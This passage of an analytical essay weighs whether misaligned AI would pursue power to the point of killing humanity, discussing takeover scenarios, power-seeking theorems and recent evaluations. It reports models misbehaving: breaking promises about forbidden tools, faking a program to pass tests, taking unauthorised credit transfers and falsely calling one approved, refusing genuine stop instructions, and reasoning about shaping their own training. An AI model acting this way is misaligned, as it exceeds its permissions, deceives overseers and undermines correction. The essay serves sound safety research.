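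The refuelling analogy supports Goal Realization and perhaps Goal Pursuit, but not Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because drivers stop when the tank is full and pay for what they take. The outcome that Yudkowsky and Soares expect requires Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, in which the AI keeps acquiring resources until it has left nothing for people to live on. The online post *But why would the AI kill us?* states a condition for this, that the AI's goals "can be better achieved with more resources". We would need to know whether the goals that real training produces meet that condition, which is much the same question that Ngo found so hard to answer about scale.

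The post gives a second reason an AI might kill people, which is that they could build another superintelligence. People might be no threat to the first AI themselves, but a rival superintelligence could be, and killing them would probably be easier than protecting everything the AI builds from whatever they come up with next. Even an AI that wanted only modest resources could have this motive, if it wanted its achievements to last. However, the AI could instead take away people's ability to build AI, which would leave them powerless but alive.

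If an AI values people only for what they can do for it, they are safe only as long as it has no more efficient way of getting the same thing. According to *Resources for Chapter 5*, also on the book's site, the chapter covers whether a superintelligence would still value humans, for instance as trading partners, and whether it would leave them alone because the universe is big. The post answers a similar objection, that people don't kill all the cows, by pointing to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after machines took over their work.

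### Why the authors can say so little about motives

Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI's goals are hard to predict, but they are very confident about what it would do, largely because of the third step. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that gets an unwitting person to help it build nanomachines, which later kill everyone at the same moment. He presents this as a lower bound on what a sufficiently powerful intelligence could do. If a takeover is that easy, a slight preference for its results is enough to motivate the AI to attempt it, as Carlsmith's later framework shows. Yudkowsky and Soares then don't need to consider how the AI feels about risk, how much effort it would put in, or what people might offer it to behave.

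Yudkowsky also has an answer to Carlsmith's question of why several AIs would make deals with each other rather than with people. He expects superintelligences to be able to reason about each other's code, which humans can't reliably do. He therefore thinks that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other and exclude humanity.

But however powerful the AI is, the argument still works only if the AI cares almost nothing about people. An AI that cared about them a little could leave them a small part of the world and still achieve its other goals almost as fully. People might still lose control of their future, which would be an existential catastrophe, but they wouldn't all die. The claim in the book's title therefore requires a stronger premise about the AI's motives than an argument for disempowerment does, and the first step has to establish that premise.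 Yudkowsky and Soares consider scenarios in which people survive, but they think these are very unlikely and that most of them would be catastrophically bad anyway.

### One goal or many

Amodei thinks that misaligned AI is a real danger, but he rejects the usual argument from instrumental convergence. As he describes it, an AI learns from many different training tasks that power helps with all of them, and then applies that lesson to the world. He objects that the argument is vague and conceptual, with many hidden assumptions. One of the most important is that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it in a purely consequentialist way. According to Amodei, Anthropic's research has found that models are much more complicated than this. They pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from the human writing they learn from, and later training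 mostly selects among these. Developers can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so it doesn't have to work out the means from the goal alone.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, calls this a strawman and quotes Yudkowsky's reply that, to simplify the explanation, writers describe an AI that wants only paperclips. Yudkowsky adds that an AI that wanted paperclips, staples and giant mechanical clocks, or even a hundred things, would act the same way, because resources help with all of them.

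Yudkowsky is right that the number of goals makes no difference in these examples, but which goals the AI has can matter a lot. Suppose the AI also wants people to remain in charge of their own affairs. If it gives this one extra goal enough weight, it won't take over. An AI that gets its motives from human writing seems more likely to have a goal like this than one whose motives are arbitrary, though it could also pick up some of the worst human motives. So Amodei's point is still relevant, even if nobody in the debate believes in an AI with a single goal.

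Zvi also denies that the argument requires consequentialism. He argues that an AI that tried to be virtuous would conclude that it is good to become more powerful, and that one that followed rules would seek power within them. This is a plausible defence of Goal Pursuit, but the rules might stop the AI from causing a catastrophe. Zvi expects the psychological complexity to fall away in sufficiently advanced systems, as he thinks it does when people become very skilled at something. This comparison seems to me weak evidence about motives, because strong chess players choose better moves than weak ones but don't necessarily have simpler reasons for playing.

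Amodei accepts what he calls a more moderate version of the pessimistic view, in which training produces many strange behaviours, some of them coherent and persistent, and some destructive. An AI might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or conclude that it is playing a video game and must defeat all other players to win. Amodei says that these cases aren't exactly power-seeking. He adds that an AI might simply have a power-hungry personality, which is a version of Ngo's second route. He therefore disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about how likely catastrophe is and how it would happen.

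### Could anything count against the argument?

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make a different criticism in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 2025), which 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists among critiques of the book. They call the book's argument unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would count against it. Yudkowsky's position is most open to this charge when applied to today's AI systems. *AGI Ruin* says that many of the worst problems won't appear until AI is already dangerous, and that an AI could behave well to deceive its developers. If so, good behaviour now is very weak evidence that later systems will be safe.

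Yudkowsky's reasons for this are that a deceptive AI would look well behaved and that nobody can safely find out what an AI would do with a real opportunity to defeat humanity. He accepts that researchers could deliberately produce some of the problems early and study them, but doubts that they would foresee all the dangerous ones or that their solutions would still work later. Parts of the book's argument can be tested now. Researchers can check whether training gives AI systems preferences that nobody intended, and Tarsney's proofs bear on when agents with unknown goals would choose power. Nobody can test in advance, however, whether a superintelligence's preferences would leave any room for people. The criticism is fair on that point, but it is a better reason to doubt the authors' confidence than to dismiss the possibility.

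Yudkowsky and Soares say that their title doesn't express complete certainty, and compare it to what someone might say on seeing a friend about to drink poison. But we know about poison because it has killed people before. Another reply is that developers bear the burden of proof. Harlan Stewart, whom Zvi quotes, accuses the AI industry of demanding definitive proof of disaster when it should have to show that its projects won't destroy the world. Stewart was responding to Amodei, but the point applies here too. The burden-of-proof argument is a good reason for caution, since even a modest chance of extinction would justify asking for evidence of safety. But it doesn't make extinction more likely, so it can't support the claim that extinction would almost certainly happen.

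## Why do sceptics call the thesis the weak step, and how good is their case?

Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He doesn't deny that power would help with a wide range of goals, but he argues that the leading defences of the thesis support only weaker claims. He examines two kinds of defence, an informal argument from flawed goals and a set of mathematical theorems.

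Thorstad states this as a claim about "a wide range of intelligent agents", but it would be enough for catastrophe if some of the systems people actually build behaved this way. A defender who makes only this narrower claim, as Ngo in effect does, has to explain why those systems would have dangerous goals.

### How misaligned would an AI have to be?

The informal defence, which Thorstad calls the argument from misalignment, holds that people will soon deploy many misaligned AI agents and that such agents would probably pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad replies that the second claim depends on how misaligned the agents are. An AI that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned, but nobody should expect it to take over the world. Slight misalignment is likely and mostly harmless, so the argument needs a reason to expect severe misalignment.

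Thorstad describes two forms severe misalignment could take. In "catastrophic underweighting", the AI cares far less than it should about people losing control. In "rapid swamping", the AI may care about this, but it could get so much of something else it wants that the gain outweighs the loss.

Swamping may be easier to reach than it sounds. Suppose an AI puts a value of 1,000 on people staying in charge and 1 on each telescope it builds. It would leave people in charge if a takeover gained it 500 telescopes, but not if it gained a million. Carlsmith's 2025 point about easy takeover helps the defenders, because an AI with a good chance of vast resources is more likely to find that they outweigh its other concerns. But the AI might lose interest after the first hundred telescopes, so we still need to know what its goals are like.

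Defenders give several reasons to expect bad goals. First, developers often reward something easier to measure than what they want. An agent rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. Second, a goal can fit the training environment and then fail elsewhere. An agent trained to open chests with keys also came to value the keys, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Finally, an AI that wanted to disempower people would have good reason to hide that goal.

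Thorstad accepts that such flaws will arise and sometimes escape notice, but points out that many of the examples come from very simple systems and that none is nearly severe enough. He expects capable systems trained on a wide range of material to make fewer of these mistakes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has imagined a superintelligence that, told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad tried this case on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI chatbot, asking it to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, it refused and replied that its goal was to save lives and end suffering.

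This is good evidence that GPT-4o can recognise a monstrous plan, and it counts against the idea that an AI would follow instructions with absurd literalness. It is much weaker evidence about what a powerful agent would do. GPT-4o gave up nothing by refusing, and the orthogonality thesis allows for an AI that understands morality but doesn't care about it. In an earlier version of the paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) separates moral understanding from moral motivation and says that anyone who expects an AI to lack the motivation must argue for that. This is fair, but an interview with a chatbot can't show that the motivation is present.

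A model's behaviour can also differ from its statements. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* (2025), by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, found that GPT-5 sometimes broke explicit promises never to use forbidden tools. Researchers at OpenAI have described models that reason so much about what a test is likely to reward that the researchers found it hard to tell whether a model thought it was in an alignment test. A refusal might therefore reflect a guess about what the questioner wants to hear.

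Understanding doesn't reliably prevent the milder flaws either. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 mini could not build a piece of database software, so it read the automatic tests and made a fake program that gave the answers needed to pass. Thorstad is right that cheating on a test is very far from disempowering humanity, but GPT-5 mini was not a simple system that misunderstood its task.

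### Counting possible goals

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will seek power. Thorstad concentrates on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, from *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021). They model an agent that moves between states of a simple world and receives a reward that depends on its current state. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave.

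Suppose an agent can enter one of two separate regions, and the larger region contains copies of all the smaller one's paths, and perhaps others. We don't know the agent's rewards, so we take any assignment of rewards to states and consider the different ways of shuffling it. Turner and colleagues prove that at least as many of these shuffled assignments favour the larger region as the smaller one. An agent that is shut down stays in a single state for ever, so in this sense most ways of assigning rewards favour keeping options open and avoiding shutdown.

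In a toy case that is not from either paper, an agent must choose one of six states and stay in it permanently. One is shutdown, and the other five are things it could do while switched on. If we draw the six rewards independently from the same distribution, each state is equally likely to be the best, so the agent avoids shutdown 5 times in 6.

Thorstad then replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If we replace shutdown with ten harmless states in the toy case, there are 15 states in total, and a harmless one is best 10 times in 15. The agent now usually chooses to be harmless, although the five alternatives have not changed.

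Thorstad thinks both possible responses are bad for the theorem. If agents would go to Dreamland, developers have an easy way to make them safe. If they wouldn't, because a sophisticated agent would see little difference between ways of counting sheep, the number of states in a region is a poor guide to what the agent will do. In the toy case, giving all ten harmless states a single shared reward lowers the chance that they are best back to 1 in 6.

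A defender could say that the things an AI might do in the outside world differ from one another much more than ways of counting sheep do, so they should be counted separately. That is plausible, but it rests on an assumption about what AI systems care about, which doesn't follow from the theorem.

The theorem also falls well short of establishing Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense. Thorstad notes that an agent which keeps its options open might use them to benefit humanity or save the whales. Avoiding shutdown would lead to catastrophe if the agent believed it had to disempower everyone to stay on, but a separate argument is needed to show that it would believe this.

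Thorstad's best objection is that nobody draws an AI's goals at random. He imagines that he could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and that he values these options at 1, −100, −150 and −500. If we shuffle the four numbers, a crime comes out best three times in four. But the number of available crimes played no part in forming his values, so the shuffle doesn't show that he was lucky not to become a criminal. Similarly, an AI's goals depend on its training and on its capacity to learn what people value. Thorstad says in the earlier version that a theorem ignoring the designers shows at most that they should use some judgement.

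This seems right, so we can't work out how likely catastrophe is by counting possible goals. But this doesn't show that trained goals will be good. Training could make power-seeking more common than it would be if goals were drawn at random, for instance if it often rewards an AI for gathering resources.

Some evidence suggests that training can push a model toward or away from convergent goals. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 versions of the language model OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at successive points late in its training. They gave each version the same 76 tasks and had another model judge whether its answers showed signs of convergent goals, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving people. The share of answers showing such signs rose from 25.0% to 46.1%, then fell to 11.8% by the end. Most of the versions came from a training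 stage that rewards answers a computer can check, as in mathematics and coding. The exact rates are uncertain because a second judge agreed with the first on only 69% of answers on average. The test also measured what the model wrote rather than what it did.

### What random desires would favour

Gallow grants the defenders their random draw and asks what would follow from it. Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia and assumes that we have no reason to expect it to prefer any outcome to any other. If Sia faces a single choice between two acts, it is then just as likely to prefer the first as the second, even if only one of them would make it rich. Three biases appear in more complicated choices:

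- Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. A gamble mixes good outcomes with bad ones, so its value tends towards the middle. A certain outcome is more likely to be the best thing on offer, and also the worst. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the chances of Sia choosing them are 38%, 33% and 29%.
- Sia is more likely to choose acts that allow more choices later. Suppose there is a different prize each day and the game ends when Sia takes one. It will take the first prize only if it prefers that to everything it could get by waiting.
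- Sia is more likely to keep its desires, at least in many simple cases. Suppose it will soon choose between two prizes, and a change of desires would make it certain to pick the first. By keeping its desires it gets whichever it now prefers. If we draw the values of the possible outcomes independently and in the same way, keeping its desires is best two times in three.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. The bias towards more choices can conflict with survival, although the two may look alike. Sia might have to choose between safely ending a game and playing a round of Russian roulette, after which Sia, if still alive, faces the same choice again. Roulette offers more possible choices, so a Sia with random desires may well be more likely to play.

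The biases that do exist are weak, because they can make an action more likely than another while leaving it unlikely overall. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. It is also unclear whether the biases favour getting rid of humanity. People might resist unpredictably, which would leave more to chance, and Sia might have fewer decisions to make in a world without them.

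Gallow's result has limits too. Resources are supposed to be useful because they improve an agent's position later, which doesn't matter in a one-off choice. The bias towards more choices is therefore the most relevant of the three, and resources often do bring more choices. Tarsney's result partly answers Gallow because it implies that almost any agent would take resources that expanded its options in every direction. Gallow has shown that random desires alone don't make catastrophe the default outcome, contrary to what Bostrom's argument seemed to imply. But this doesn't settle how a particular AI would behave when resources are easy to get and useful to it.

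Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler argue that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, because abandoning a goal does not in itself mean failing to take the necessary means to any goal the agent still has.

### How current AI systems behave

Gallow concludes that we need empirical work on what AI systems will want, and Amodei's complaint that the usual argument is too conceptual suggests the same need. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports one of the more careful tests, which gave ten language models seven realistic office tasks, each with an approved method and a shortcut. In one task, a cloud service is about to run short of money. The approved method is to scale services down and request more funds, and the shortcut is to take credits from another team without the finance department's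 permission.

Each task came in eight versions so that the researchers could change one condition at a time. Each model attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program checked what the model had done to the files and services, so the results did not depend on the model's own account.

Models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. When an approved route was available, they nearly always used it. Two Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced none.

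| Change | Effect on the rate, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Block the approved route, so that only the shortcut can finish the task | +15.7 (from 4 to 37 of 210 runs) |
| Permit the shortcut | +6.2 |
| Make the rules vague | +4.8 |
| Describe success as critical | 0.0 |
| Add existential stakes to critical ones | −0.5 |
| Make a permitted shortcut useless for the task | −7.6 |

The last row matters most for the thesis. The models had permission in both cases, so the drop suggests that they took the shortcut partly because it was useful. This is evidence for Goal Pursuit on a small scale. But each model was working on the task it had been given, so the experiment doesn't test whether many different final goals lead to the same behaviour. Some of the shortcuts also aren't classic convergent goals. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that the behaviour doesn't by itself confirm the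 thesis.

The experiment gives no support to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The stakes were low, and the researchers saw no coherent planning against users. In a small follow-up, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the approved route was blocked, but a simple reminder of the policy cut this to 4 of 18. Some of the models' final reports were false, including one that described an unauthorised transfer as "finance-approved". The researchers don't treat this as proof of deliberate deception, but it is another reason to judge models by what they do rather than by what they report.

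Azarm and colleagues also found low rates of power-seeking. They had seven models work as system administrators on a total of 2,800 tasks. After correcting for the AI judge's errors, they estimated that the rate for each model was between 0% and about 5%. Telling the models that poor results would lead to termination did not raise the average rate. The rate was about nine times as high on tasks that took 16 to 20 steps as on those that took five or fewer, which is a reason for caution about longer projects. Some of the measured power-seeking may be confusion, since the model with the highest rate, Gemini 2.5 Pro, often started tasks before anyone had assigned them to it.

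Claude Opus 4.6 scored only about 1% for power-seeking, but it rejected 60% to 70% of genuine instructions to abandon its work, mistaking them for messages from someone impersonating the operators. Azarm and colleagues counted these refusals separately from power-seeking. An AI can therefore resist correction without reasoning that it needs to stay on to achieve its goals. Such resistance is still dangerous, but it isn't good evidence for instrumental convergence.

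The clearest recent sign of a convergent goal that nobody was trying to elicit comes from Apollo Research. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes transcripts from routine tests in which the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions might shape later models through training, even though the tests mentioned neither training nor future models. For example, it considered that a bad action now might be reinforced and become more likely later. It appeared to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted.

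This resembles goal preservation, the entry on Bostrom's list for which Gallow also found some support. It bears on Goal Pursuit because the model took these effects into account when deciding how to act, though only occasionally. Højmark and Newman suspect that the habit grew out of reasoning about how to earn rewards in training, so it may not reflect a general concern to preserve its goals. The behaviour is not evidence that the model would disempower people to protect those goals. The worry is that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, keep its goals and act on them afterwards.
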